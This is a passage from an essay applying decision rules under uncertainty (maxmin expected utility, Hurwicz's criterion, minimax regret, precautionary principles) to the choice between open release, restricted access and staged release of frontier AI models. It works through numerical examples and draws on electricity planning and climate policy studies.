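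Maximin also requires a threshold for deciding which dangers to include. The philosopher David Resnik separates plausibility from probability. He counts a threat as plausible if there are scientific arguments for it, such as precedent or analogy, even if we think it almost impossible. By that standard, one person may include permanent worldwide tyranny and leave out extinction by an engineered virus, while another does the reverse, and maximin will then lead them to opposite choices. A numerical threshold would be clearer, and judging whether a danger falls above or below it is usually easier than estimating the exact probability. But people can disagree about that too. With a threshold of 1%, the median expert in the 2022 forecasting tournament would count extinction from AI as realistic, but the median forecaster would not.

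## Rules that work with ranges of probability

People who cannot agree on a probability may still agree on upper and lower bounds for it. Sunstein calls this bounded uncertainty. A regulator might know that the chance of some harm is between 10% and 20% and have no reason to prefer any figure inside that range. If the range is as narrow as 1.99% to 2%, the regulator faces something close to ordinary risk and can use expected value. If it runs from 1% to 99%, the regulator knows almost nothing about the probability, yet maximin gives the same answer as it does for the narrow range.

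### Break-even analysis

Sometimes a range settles the choice without any special rule. Sunstein imagines a cybersecurity regulation that would cost $100 million and bring benefits of between $150 million and $5 billion. Nobody can say where in the range the benefits will fall, but even the lowest figure exceeds the cost, so the government should go ahead. The same reasoning can count against restrictions. If a new technology costs society $500 million and its benefits are between $600 million and $500 billion, a ban would be a mistake. Sunstein calls this break-even analysis.

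Open release and restricted access break even along the tie line from the shared table, *m* = 0.25 + 0.3125*c*. Someone who is sure that the probability of misuse is between 0.05 and 0.2 can choose open release without knowing anything about concentration, because the line never drops below 0.25. Someone who is sure that the probability of misuse is between 0.45 and 0.6, and that of concentration is below 0.15, can choose restricted access. Given the table's scores, each conclusion holds for every probability within the stated ranges.

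The method fails when the range extends to both sides of the line, as it does if the probability of misuse is between 0.1 and 0.4 and the probability of power concentration is between 0.1 and 0.2. Anyone in this position needs another rule.

### The lowest expected value in the range

*Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, the 1961 paper that made Ellsberg's puzzle famous, also describes a version with two urns. One holds 50 red balls and 50 black ones. The other holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown ratio. You win $100 if you draw the colour you bet on. Most people do not care which colour they bet on, but for either colour they would rather draw from the urn with known contents. As with the 90-ball urn, no single probability fits these choices. A small minority prefer the unknown urn for both colours, which is just as hard to reconcile with a single probability. Savage himself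 made such choices and stood by them on reflection, even though the choices break his own axioms.

The economists Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, explain the majority's choice by supposing that people with too little information to form one probability keep a whole set of them. For each option they work out the expected value under every probability in the set, and they judge the option by the lowest result. If *C* is the set, the rule is to choose the option *a* with the largest value of

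min over all *p* in *C* of Σ *p*(*s*) × *u*(*a*, *s*)

where the sum runs over the states. A bet on red from the known urn is worth $50 on average. A bet on red from the unknown urn might be worth nothing, because that urn may contain no red balls, and the same goes for black.

This rule is the same as expected value when the set contains only one probability, and it becomes maximin when the set contains every possible probability, because one of those probabilities makes each option's worst state certain.

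With misuse at 0.1 to 0.4 and concentration at 0.1 to 0.2, each option has its lowest expected value when both probabilities are at the top of their ranges:

- Open release: 0.4 × 10 + 0.2 × 50 + 0.4 × 100 = 54
- Restricted access: 0.4 × 70 + 0.2 × 5 + 0.4 × 80 = 61
- Staged release: 0.4 × 45 + 0.2 × 35 + 0.4 × 85 = 59

Restricted access wins. If the ranges are swapped, so that misuse has a probability of 0.1 to 0.2 and concentration 0.1 to 0.4, open release wins with 62, staged release gets 57 and restricted access drops to 48.

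In both cases, the danger with the higher upper bound determines the choice. The lower bounds have no effect, because every option does best in the calm state and so gets worse as either danger becomes more likely. But that higher upper bound also has to be high enough. With upper bounds of 0.2 for misuse and 0.1 for concentration, open release still scores higher than restricted access, 77 to 70.5.

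In these examples the rule gives the same answer as expected value calculated at the upper bounds. The rule is more distinctive when one danger becomes less likely as the other becomes more likely. Suppose someone is sure that the chance of trouble is 50% but does not know how that chance divides between misuse and concentration, so that *m* and *c* add up to 0.5 and each could be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.4. Open release has a lowest expected value of 59, when the trouble is mostly misuse, and restricted access has a lowest of 49, when it is mostly concentration. Staged release never falls below 61, so the rule favors it. Expected value would favor staged release only if *m* were between 0.30 and about 0.32.

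Gilboa and Schmeidler proved, much as Savage did for expected value, that anyone whose preferences meet certain conditions chooses as if by this rule, with a particular set of probabilities. One condition is that if you are indifferent between two options, tossing a coin to choose between them is at least as good as either. This makes sense for the unknown urn, because letting a coin decide whether you bet on red or black gives you an even chance of winning whatever the urn contains. But the theorem, like Savage's, derives beliefs from choices, so it gives no way to decide whether the upper bound for misuse should be 0.4 or 0.2.

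It is also doubtful that people dislike unknown odds as generally as the urns suggest. In *Ambiguity Aversion is the Exception*, Kocher, Lahno and Trautmann (2015) had more than 500 people choose between a bag of coloured chips with known proportions and one with unknown proportions. Depending on the group, participants could win or lose €20, and the chance was one in two or one in ten. People avoided the unknown bag when they had a moderate chance of a gain, as in the original puzzle. With losses or low probabilities, they were mostly indifferent or preferred the unknown bag. Both dangers in the shared table are losses, so these results are poor evidence that people want extra caution about them. People could still be right to want it, since €20 bets are a weak guide to how a government should treat mass death.

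### Hurwicz's mixture of best and worst

Sunstein's complaint that maximin ignores miracles has a simple answer, which is to count the best outcome as well. The economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed this in a 1951 discussion paper, according to the blog post *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020). The chooser picks a weight α between 0 and 1 and scores each option as

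α × best outcome + (1 − α) × worst outcome

At α = 0 this is maximin, and at α = 1 the chooser looks only at the best outcome.

On the original scores, open release beats restricted access at every weight, because its worst outcome (10 against 5) and its best (100 against 80) are both better. If restricted access scores 15 in the concentration state instead of 5, maximin favours it by 15 to 10. With a weight of α on the best outcome, open release then gets 10 + 90α and restricted access gets 15 + 65α, so open release scores higher once α exceeds 0.2. Staged release, at 35 + 50α, beats both until α reaches 0.625.

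Hurwicz also suggested a version for ranges, which mixes the highest and lowest expected values instead of the best and worst outcomes. If the probability of misuse is 0.1 to 0.4 and that of concentration is 0.1 to 0.2, the expected value ranges from 54 to 86 for open release, 59 to 76 for staged release, and 61 to 71.5 for restricted access. Restricted access scores highest if α is below about 0.31, and open release does if α is above a third. Between those values, staged release is slightly ahead.

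No evidence about AI can settle what α should be, because α measures the chooser's attitude. Two people who agree on every score and every range can still disagree about it. The simple version of the rule also ignores everything between the extremes. Open release's 50 in the concentration state could fall to 11 without changing its score under the rule, even though its advocates care mostly about that number.

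### What could narrow the ranges

It may be better to find out more. For misuse, the most direct evidence comes from experiments on whether AI makes people more capable of causing harm. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran the largest trial of this kind in a physical laboratory. They recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and gave them 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The participants worked alone on five tasks that together model how a scientist would build a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless stand-in. The researchers randomly gave 77 participants the internet and the leading models of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and gave the other 76 only the internet. The staff who assessed the results did not know who was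 in which group. The models ran without the usual safety filters, which makes the trial relevant to open-weight models, whose safeguards users can remove.

The main measure was whether people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%), and this difference is well within chance. The AI group did somewhat better on most individual tasks, particularly growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded compared with 55.3% of the group without AI. They also got further through the procedures on 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Pooling these results after the fact, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62 times. Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

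The researchers had expected 18.8% of participants to succeed without AI and 40.4% with it, but far fewer did. As a result, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success on the core tasks. The main result therefore does not show that AI makes no difference, though the pooled estimate makes a very large effect on novices look unlikely. Participants also received materials and a laboratory, and they worked on separate tasks instead of a complete project. The models are now well over a year old. Hong and colleagues warn against using the results to estimate the worst that frontier models could do.

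The trial is a reason to give less weight to the idea that any student with a chatbot could already build a virus in 2025, but I would not lower the upper bound of *m* for current models much because of it. It measured only how much older models helped novices, which is one part of what the misuse state covers. It did not study trained biologists, well-funded groups, cyber attacks or the speed of defence. Under Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule, only the upper bound matters. With the upper bound for concentration at 0.2, the one for misuse would have to fall from 0.4 to below 0.3 for the rule to favour open release.

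A comparable trial for abuse of AI control is probably impossible, because researchers cannot give the strongest models to a random set of governments, withhold them from others, and compare how many become tyrannies. Smaller studies could still help by testing whether a model would assist an official in breaking the law, or whether auditors would notice a company secretly using its best model. Historians can also look at how often leaders gave up emergency powers. But people who know they are being watched may behave well until nobody can remove them, and the person who abuses the system may be a successor who was not part of the test.

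This difference can count against restricted access even without evidence that its controllers are more likely to abuse it. Suppose both dangers start with an upper bound of 0.4, so staged release wins. Better experiments then lower the upper bound for misuse to 0.2, but the bound for concentration stays at 0.4 because nobody can test that danger. Open release now wins with 62. That may be the right choice, but restricted access lost partly because its main danger is harder to study.

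Under this rule, evidence that only narrows the misuse range can never help restricted access against open release. Such evidence either lowers the upper bound, which helps open release more than restricted access, or leaves it unchanged. For example, a study that raised the lower bound from 0.1 to 0.35 would not affect the comparison. Supporters of restriction would need evidence that the original range was too low.

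They could also try to raise the scores. Courts, independent inspectors or a division of control among several bodies might make abuse less damaging, even if nobody could measure how likely it was. In the example where open release wins with a score of 62, restricted access would match it if its score in the concentration state rose from 5 to 40. That is a large improvement to expect from such checks, but people can at least examine and argue about a proposed set of them.

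### Weighing weak evidence up or down

Rules that use the lowest expected value give extra weight to an uncertain danger. The less anyone knows about the danger, the higher the upper bound on its probability tends to be, and the more it affects the choice. According to the summary of Ellsberg's 1961 paper, many people act this way, as if the worst outcomes were somewhat more likely than in their best estimates.

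Some advocates of open access instead give less weight to a danger when the evidence for it is weak, roughly as if its probability were at the bottom of the range. Zuckerberg waits for harmful examples of biological misuse, and Narayanan and Kapoor place the burden of proof on those who want restrictions.

If ignorance alone can raise the upper bound, anyone can block a technology by describing a disaster that nobody can rule out. But waiting for harmful examples works best when people can reverse course afterwards, and a developer cannot recall published weights. Restriction could also lead to a government that nobody can remove, so its supporters cannot wait for examples of abuse either.

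Using one approach for misuse and the other for concentration without giving a reason seems hard to defend. With the first pair of ranges, 0.1 to 0.4 for misuse and 0.1 to 0.2 for concentration, discounting misuse and weighting up concentration favours open release, 81 to 64. Doing the reverse favours restricted access, 68.5 to 59. Discounting both favours open release, 86 to 71.5, and weighting up both favours restricted access, 61 to 54. If an advocate says only that they are "being careful about uncertainty", readers can't tell which of these calculations they made.

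### Plans that change when evidence arrives

Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2009), in *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature*, object that if choices like those in Ellsberg's puzzle are rational, so is behaviour most economists would consider absurd, such as avoiding information or letting sunk costs affect a decision. The urn with 30 red balls and 60 black or yellow ones shows how someone could come to avoid information.

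A woman who follows Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule can bet on "black or yellow" or on "red or yellow". She chooses the first because its probability of winning is exactly two thirds, whereas the second's could be as low as one third if there are no yellow balls. Someone then draws a ball, tells her it is not yellow, and offers to let her switch. Her choice is now between black and red, and she switches because there may be no black balls, whereas the chance of red is at least one third. If the ball had been yellow, both bets would have won. She could have predicted that hearing the news would leave her with the bet she had rejected, and she might have paid not to hear it. Someone with a single probability, updated in the standard way, never has this problem.

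Siniscalchi argues in reply, in *Two out of three ain't bad*, that such behaviour reflects a trade-off between information and commitment. This woman still values information, but she also values being able to commit to a plan, and hearing the news without being able to commit gives her only the information. If she could bind herself to keep her first bet, the news would do her no harm.

Epstein and Schneider (2003) show that plans made under the rule stay consistent if and only if the person updates every probability in the set by Bayes' rule and the set is "rectangular". Roughly, this means that combining the chance of a piece of news under one probability in the set with the beliefs after that news under another always gives a probability that is also in the set. The urn's set is not rectangular. It includes the possibility that there are no yellow balls, which makes the news "not yellow"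 certain, and the possibility that there are no black balls, in which case the ball must be red after that news. Combining the two makes red certain from the start, although everyone knows that only 30 of the 90 balls are red. Making the set rectangular would restore consistency, but she would have to include a probability that the evidence has already ruled out.

The problem matters most for staged release, which is a plan to restrict now and open later. A government might adopt the plan under this rule, get the sort of test results it expected, and then have to keep the models closed under the same rule. A law that fixed the tests and the release date in advance would provide the commitment that Siniscalchi's reply calls for, but it would also make it harder for the government to change course if the tests revealed a danger nobody had foreseen.

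## Minimax regret: limiting the cost of a wrong choice

Maximin and the lowest-expected-value rule both rank options by how badly they could turn out. Savage thought that looking only at the worst case was too pessimistic. In a 1951 review of a book by Wald, he suggested looking instead at how much better the chooser could have done, as Dominitz and Manski (2025) recount in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*. Economists call his rule minimax regret.

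The regret of an option in a given state is the gap between its score there and the best score that any available option gets there. With *u*(*a*, *s*) as the score of option *a* in state *s*, the regret is

*R*(*a*, *s*) = [max over all options *b* of *u*(*b*, *s*)] − *u*(*a*, *s*)

and the rule is to choose the *a* with the smallest value of

max over all *s* of *R*(*a*, *s*)

An option's regret in each state is the best score in that column of the shared table minus the option's own score. The best scores are 70 in the misuse state (from restricted access), and 50 in the concentration state and 100 in the calm state (both from open release).

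| Option | Misuse | Concentration | Calm | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open release | 70 − 10 = 60 | 50 − 50 = 0 | 100 − 100 = 0 | 60 |
| Restricted access | 70 − 70 = 0 | 50 − 5 = 45 | 100 − 80 = 20 | 45 |
| Staged release | 70 − 45 = 25 | 50 − 35 = 15 | 100 − 85 = 15 | 25 |

Staged release has by far the lowest maximum regret. Removing it leaves the best score in each column unchanged, so restricted access ranks next, with a maximum regret of 45 against 60 for open release. Under maximin, open release ranked higher than restricted access because its worst score was 10 rather than 5.

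The two rules give different results because maximin compares the 10 with the 5, while minimax regret compares each of them with what the other option would have achieved. If attackers have the upper hand, open release yields 10 and restricted access would have yielded 70, a regret of 60. If the controllers are abusive, restricted access yields 5 and open release would have yielded 50, a regret of 45. In that second case, restricted access falls 95 points short of a perfect score of 100, but about half of that shortfall would also have occurred under open release.

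The result depends on the sizes of these gaps. If open release scored more than 25 in the misuse state, its largest regret would fall below 45 and it would be the better choice in the two-way comparison. Someone who thinks society would cope tolerably with attackers, and gives open release 50 in that state, should prefer it under this rule too.

### Losses that no option could avoid

Suppose the misuse state is 9 points worse than people thought under every policy. Open release now scores 1 there and restricted access scores 61. Between these two, maximin switches from open release to restricted access, because open release's worst score is now 1 and restricted access's is still 5. The regrets do not change, because the gaps between the policies' scores in each state are the same as before.

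Minimax regret is useful when some costs are hard to estimate but don't depend on the decision. Anderson and Zachary (2022), in *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty*, give the example of planning how many power stations Britain will need when nobody knows whether homes will switch to hydrogen heating. The cost of building hydrogen pipes could determine how many power stations to build under maximin, but planners using minimax regret can leave it out.

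Minimax regret also deals with Bostrom's objection to maximin. In the column where everyone dies soon regardless of policy, the scores of 3, 2 and 1 give regrets of 0, 1 and 2. These are far too small to affect the choice, so there is no need to settle whether the column is realistic enough to include.

Minimax regret is also less cautious than maximin. Maximin selects an option that yields 7 or 6 over one that yields 15 or 5. The first option's largest regret is 8 and the second's is 1, so minimax regret selects the second. Sunstein's complaint about miracles is also somewhat weaker against minimax regret. If open release might lead to an extraordinary medical advance that restriction would prevent, the missed advance counts as a regret of restriction.

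But the rule ignores probabilities. Even if the 15 had a one-in-a-million chance, minimax regret would still choose the second option and accept an almost certain loss of 1. It can give too much weight to an unlikely missed opportunity, just as maximin can to an unlikely disaster.

Anderson and Zachary describe a version for people who know only a range for each probability. It ranks options by their highest expected regret under any probabilities in those ranges. If the probability of misuse is 0.1 to 0.4 and that of concentration is 0.1 to 0.2, the highest expected regret is 19 for staged release, 23 for restricted access and 24 for open release. Staged release is therefore the best option under this version, whereas restricted access was best under Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule for the same ranges.

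They also compared the two basic rules on random problems with three options and two equally likely scenarios, where each cost was a random number between 0 and 1. The average cost was 0.343 when they minimized the worst possible cost and 0.329 when they minimized the largest regret. The advantage is small, and there is no particular reason to think the choice over AI resembles these random problems.

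Minimax regret requires more than the ranking of outcomes that maximin uses, because the chooser has to judge whether the 60 points at stake in the misuse state matter more than the 45 at stake in the concentration state.

### How the list of options changes the answer

A fourth option is forced dispersal, under which governments publish all frontier weights and break up the leading developers. It scores 0 in the misuse state, because attackers get all the weights and no strong developer is left to help the defence. It scores 95 in the concentration state, because nobody can dominate, and 60 in the calm state, because the break-up slows useful research.

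Leave staged release aside for the moment. The best score in the concentration state rises from 50 to 95, and the regrets become:

| Option | Misuse | Concentration | Calm | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open release | 60 | 45 | 0 | 60 |
| Restricted access | 0 | 90 | 20 | 90 |
| Forced dispersal | 70 | 0 | 40 | 70 |

Adding forced dispersal as an option makes open release a better choice than restricted access under minimax regret, reversing their earlier order. The order changes even though nobody is going to choose forced dispersal and adding it doesn't affect what the other two policies would do.

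Forced dispersal adds 45 points of regret to both open release and restricted access in the concentration state, so the difference between them there is still 45. Concentration was already the worst state for restricted access, so that option's largest regret doubles from 45 to 90. The largest regret for open release doesn't change, because its worst state is misuse.

It seems even stranger that open release wins when all three options are available but loses to each of the others when only two are. If the only alternative is restricted access, open release's largest regret is 60 and restricted access's is 45. If the only alternative is forced dispersal, open release's largest regret is 45 and forced dispersal's is 40.

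If staged release is available too, its largest regret rises from 25 to 60, and it ties with open release.

In 1954 the statistician Herman Chernoff called this kind of reversal a very serious objection to the rule. He thought the presence of an undesirable option should not affect the choice among the others. The economist Charles Manski replies in *Partial Prescriptions For Decisions With Partial Knowledge* (2008) that Chernoff gave no argument beyond his own sense of what is reasonable, and did not show that people who use minimax regret end up worse off. In Manski's view, a decision maker wants to do well with the options that actually exist, and does not need to be consistent with what they would have chosen from some other list.

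This argument has some merit, because what people could have achieved seems relevant to how badly they chose. If governments could break up the developers and almost eliminate the danger of domination, a policy that lets domination happen is a worse failure than it would be if nothing could have stopped it. But the same applies to open release, which also falls 45 points short in that state. That shortfall does not affect the rule's result because the rule uses only each policy's largest regret.

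Regret also, oddly, compares each policy with a set of scores that no single policy achieves. With forced dispersal on the list, the best scores in the three columns are 70, 95 and 100, and each comes from a different policy. Manski acknowledges this but does not consider it a reason to reject the rule.

The practical worry is that people can manipulate the choice by adding options. Anderson and Zachary prove that someone can make an option win by adding a suitable extra one, provided that the favoured option is the single best in at least one scenario and that there is no limit on how good or bad the addition may be. They have in mind firms that propose projects to a public planner, but lobbyists could do the same with AI policy.

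For example, supporters of restriction could add a worldwide halt to frontier AI to the original three options. Suppose the halt scores 95 in the misuse state, 40 in the concentration state and 10 in the calm state. The largest regret then rises from 25 to 50 for staged release but stays at 45 for restricted access, so restricted access wins. If supporters of openness then add forced dispersal, the largest regrets are 60 for staged release, 85 for open release and at least 90 for every other option, so staged release wins again.

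Manski's reply offers some protection because it applies only to options that are available. No single government can halt AI development worldwide or break up developers in other countries. But people who disagree about AI policy will often also disagree about what is feasible, and under this rule that disagreement can determine the outcome, even if everyone agrees that the option whose feasibility is disputed is a bad one.

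It may help to compare each option with the median option in each scenario instead of the best one, as Anderson and Zachary suggest, so that adding one extreme option has less influence on the result. Under this version of the rule, staged release ranks first in the shared table whether or not forced dispersal is included.

### The cost of being wrong in each direction

Both sides of the debate about access argue from the cost of mistakes, though they do not name minimax regret.

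Narayanan and Kapoor's essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute nearly sets out a regret table in words. They expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity did, with people and organisations remaining in control. If they are right, drastic measures to contain a superintelligence would make things "much worse" by concentrating power, which worsens the ordinary harms of a new technology, such as inequality. If they are wrong, the policies they favour, including open releases, could lead to a superintelligence that nobody controls. They think policymakers should pursue those policies cautiously for now and be ready to change course.

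They also recommend "no regret" policies, such as whistleblower protections and early warning systems for AI risks. These measures should help however AI develops, so there is much less need for a rule to choose them.

The argument for openness assumes that mistaken restriction would do more harm than mistaken openness. Narayanan and Kapoor support this partly by arguing that restriction would not work, because the knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread, the cost of training one is insignificant for a state, and malicious actors can ignore licensing rules.

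This is a good argument under minimax regret, which counts only avoidable losses. If restricted access would score 30 in the misuse state instead of 70, because attackers would get strong models anyway, the regret of open release there falls from 60 to 20. Between the two policies, open release has the lower maximum regret whenever restricted access would score below 55 in that state. So a supporter of restriction has to show both that attackers are dangerous and that restriction would stop most of them.

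Being ready to change course is a weaker safeguard, since nobody can recall published weights. It works only if the warning comes before somebody publishes the dangerous model.

Advocates of safety restrictions, by contrast, argue that unnecessary caution would delay the benefits of open models by a few years, while mistaken openness could lead to a catastrophe. In the shared table, these losses are 20 points for restricted access in the calm state and 60 for open release in the misuse state.

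That comparison leaves out the concentration column and assumes that caution causes only a temporary delay. But the people with the power to lift the restrictions may be the ones who benefit from them. It may also be hard to tell whether caution was necessary, since ten years without an attack could mean that the models were never dangerous or that the restrictions worked. Even a temporary delay does permanent harm to people who die waiting for a treatment.

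With the concentration column included, the largest regret of restricted access is 45, still lower than the 60 for open release. The 45 is based on the assumption that open release would be only a partial defence against domination, with a score of 50. If it would score above 65, restricted access has the larger regret and the rule favours open release. The safety argument therefore depends on both a terrible outcome from misuse and either controllers whom others can remove or a world in which open models would not have done much to stop them.

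In *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*, Manski (2026) criticises a similar imbalance in medicine. Researchers testing a new treatment against the existing one usually allow a 5% chance of wrongly concluding that the new one differs and a 10% to 20% chance of missing a real difference. Manski says that the theory of such tests does not justify treating the two errors differently, and that the tests leave out how much patients lose from each. Minimax regret treats both errors the same way and takes the size of the loss into account.

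Narayanan and Kapoor place the burden of proof on those who want restrictions. This resembles the medical convention, with openness as the existing treatment. Their political argument for this may be right, but it does not show that wrongly restricting AI does more damage than wrongly leaving it open.

### British electricity planning

British planners have used minimax regret for years under the name "least worst regret". Each year the electricity system operator, National Grid, recommended how much generating capacity the country should secure for a future winter. Too little capacity risks blackouts, and too much means paying for power stations that nobody needs.

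Anderson and Zachary examined the 2015 report, which covered the winter of 2019–20. National Grid valued electricity that customers wanted but could not get at £17,000 per megawatt-hour, and put the cost of new capacity at £49,000 per megawatt. It considered five main scenarios and 14 variations, such as a harsher winter. It calculated the regret for each possible amount of capacity in all 19 scenarios, and 47.8 gigawatts had the smallest maximum regret.

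Only two of the 19 scenarios affected this figure, the one that required the most capacity and the one that required the least. As planners add capacity, regret falls in the first and rises in the second, and the rule selects the capacity at which the two are equal. The other 17 scenarios could change without affecting the answer, so long as none became more extreme than those two. Both of the decisive scenarios were variations, not among the five that National Grid treated as its main ones.

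Anderson and Zachary show that this is a general feature of such problems. Two scenarios are enough to determine the result when the decision is a single quantity, and three are enough when it is two quantities. The proof requires some conditions on how the costs vary. They presented the analysis to National Grid, which examined the scenarios more thoroughly in its 2017 report and found that the recommendation held up. In 2021 a government-appointed expert panel was still concerned about how extreme the two decisive scenarios were.

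A government deciding how long to delay the release of a model would face the same difficulty. Because the length of the delay is a single quantity, the answer would depend on two scenarios, the one in which releasing too early would be most disastrous and the one in which releasing too late would be. The government could avoid assigning probabilities to these scenarios, but it would still have to decide how extreme a scenario must be before leaving it out. That decision is hard even for British winters, which have long records, and would be harder for AI, which has no comparable records.

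### A climate policy for people who disagree

Climate policy is closer to the AI problem, because people disagree about values as well as facts. To compare present and future costs, economists mark down future costs by a yearly percentage called the discount rate. The rate depends partly on how fast the economy will grow and partly on how much we should care about later generations. The lower the rate, the stronger the case for cutting emissions quickly.

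*Minimax-Regret Climate Policy with Deep Uncertainty in Climate Modeling and Intergenerational Discounting* (DeCanio, Manski and Sanstad, 2022) combines six climate models with seven discount rates from 1% to 7%, and treats each of the 42 combinations as a possible state of the world. It compares 43 policies, which are the best policy for each state and a policy of doing nothing. A policy's regret in a given state is how much more it costs than the best policy for that state, counting both emissions cuts and climate damage.

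With middle estimates of the costs of emission cuts and climate damage, a policy designed for a 2% discount rate had the smallest maximum regret, 0.273 on the study's scale of discounted costs. DeCanio and colleagues repeated the calculation for nine combinations of cost and damage estimates, and a 2% policy had the smallest maximum regret in all nine. In seven of them, the chosen policy kept peak warming below 2°C even under the most sensitive climate model. In the other two, where cutting emissions was most expensive, warming reached about 2.2°C and 2.7°C.

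One of their examples helps explain why the rule selected a low discount rate. At a rate of 5%, doing nothing costs 0.79% of the value of all future world output, and the best policy costs 0.51%. At 1%, doing nothing costs 42% and the best policy 3.5%. Doing too little is therefore a much larger mistake if the low rate is right. The rule still selected a rate above 1%, because a policy designed for 1% spends too much if a higher rate is correct.

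The result is sensitive to the most extreme states, as Anderson and Zachary would expect. Some economists defend a discount rate of zero, but DeCanio and colleagues' model has no solution at that rate, so they used 1% as an approximation. The planner in the model also chooses a policy once and never revises it, whereas a real government could learn from experience.

DeCanio and colleagues suggest that minimax regret could help people with incompatible values agree, since it limits how far the policy falls short by anyone's standards. The regrets in the table for AI access can be read as each side's complaints. Someone convinced that attackers would win has a complaint of 60 points against open release, while someone convinced that the controllers would abuse their power has a complaint of 45 against restricted access. Nobody's complaint against staged release exceeds 25. That could be a reason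 to accept the compromise, if each side trusts the other's numbers. But each side has an incentive to exaggerate, because a larger complaint has more influence.

Cai (2025), in *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models*, reviews several other uses of the rule in the same field, including a study of research spending on farm productivity, and considers minimax regret less conservative than maximin. These studies all use economic models to calculate what each policy would cost in each state. Nobody has a comparable model of what happens when a developer publishes frontier weights, so the accuracy of the 60 and the 45 depends on the judgement of the person who chose them.

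### Manski's defence and the case for splitting the difference

Manski has argued for minimax regret for many years, but he does not think everyone must use it. In the 2008 paper, the only rule he requires when nothing is known about probabilities is to reject an option if another is at least as good in every state and better in at least one. This rule eliminates no option in the shared table. He regards maximin, minimax regret and expected value as reasonable ways to choose, and says that a decision analyst should describe them without prescribing one. A government that chose open release by maximin would therefore not be irrational in his view.

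What attracts Manski to minimax regret is that it measures how much people lose by not knowing the true state. It also gives them a reason to diversify. Manski considers a planner who must choose between treatments A and B for a large group of patients and doesn't know which is better. Giving everyone A risks a large loss if B is better, and the reverse is true of giving everyone B. If the planner can divide the patients, minimax regret recommends giving some of them each treatment. The share that gets B is

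largest regret of A ÷ (largest regret of A + largest regret of B)

Maximin would still give everyone the same treatment.

For a mixture of open release and restricted access, the formula gives restricted access a share of 60 ÷ 105, or about 57%. If the mixture's scores were simply the weighted average of the two policies' scores, its largest regret would be about 26, almost as low as that of staged release.

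Anderson and Zachary give an example in which this kind of hedging has an awkward consequence. A planner is considering two identical projects under two scenarios. For each project, building it carries a regret of 3 in the first scenario, and not building it carries a regret of 4 in the second. A planner who considers each project separately will build both, because 3 is less than 4. But a planner who considers them together will build only one, since the largest regret is then 4, compared with 6 for building both and 8 for building neither. A government that applied the rule to proposed AI restrictions one at a time could therefore adopt all of them, even though it would have adopted only some if it had applied the rule to them together.

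Manski's medical example also assumes that one patient's treatment does not affect another patient's health. That assumption does not hold for access to AI, because if a government lets developers publish 43% of the strongest models and restricts the rest, an attacker needs only one of the published ones. The misuse score might then be close to 10, the score for open release, rather than the 44 that averaging would give. A mixture is more plausible if it separates models by what they can do, so that developers publish those that help a dissident organise a protest and hold back those that help someone build a virus.

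## Precautionary principles: acting before harm is proven

A government that holds back a model because it might help someone build a virus is acting before anyone has shown that the model would help. Environmental regulators have argued about decisions like this for half a century. *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle* (Kaivanto, 2025) traces the precautionary principle to West Germany in the 1970s, when the country faced acid rain and pollution in the North Sea. More than twenty definitions now exist, but they share the idea that people should sometimes act to prevent a serious harm before they can prove that it will happen.

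### The parts of a precautionary principle

Daniel Steel's *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* follows earlier writers in dividing a precautionary principle into three parts. The harm condition sets how bad the possible outcome must be, and the knowledge condition sets how much evidence for it there must be. The remedy is what people should do when both conditions are met, such as impose a ban, run a test, delay or add a warning label.

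Someone worried about open-weight models might adopt the precautionary principle that a developer should not publish a model's weights if the model could help cause mass death and experts can describe a plausible way for that to happen. If experts instead had to demonstrate it in a laboratory, the principle would hold back far fewer models, although the harm and the remedy would be the same.

The best-known weak version comes from the Rio Declaration, a 1992 United Nations statement. Under it, where damage might be serious or irreversible, governments should not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective protection. This rules out opposing restrictions on open models purely because nobody has proved that attackers would outpace defenders, or opposing checks on licensed developers purely because nobody has proved that they would abuse their position. But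 it doesn't settle whether to choose open release or restricted access, and deciding which protections are "cost-effective" still requires comparing costs and benefits.

A stronger version came out of a 1998 meeting of scientists, lawyers and activists at Wingspread in Wisconsin. It covers any threat to health or the environment, does not mention costs, and places the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity. In 2002 the president of Friends of the Earth went further and told a Senate committee that an activity with a risk of significant damage should stop "until scientific evidence shows that the damage will not occur". This standard is higher than the one American criminal courts use, as Kaivanto points out, and no developer could meet it for a frontier model.

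Some proposals for AI resemble the strong version. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) describes bipartisan proposals in Congress under which developers could publish a frontier model only with a licence, and only if its risk was low. Who bears the burden under such rules depends on what counts as the activity. If the activity is publishing weights, the burden falls on developers who want to publish. If it is training the strongest models at all, the burden also falls on licensed developers who would keep the weights private, and restricted access is no longer the cautious default.

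Other versions of the principle apply only to catastrophes. Gardiner's version uses maximin under Rawls's conditions. *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (Taleb, Read and colleagues, 2014) reserves the principle for harm that could spread through a whole system and end in irreversible ruin, and leaves ordinary dangers to cost-benefit analysis.

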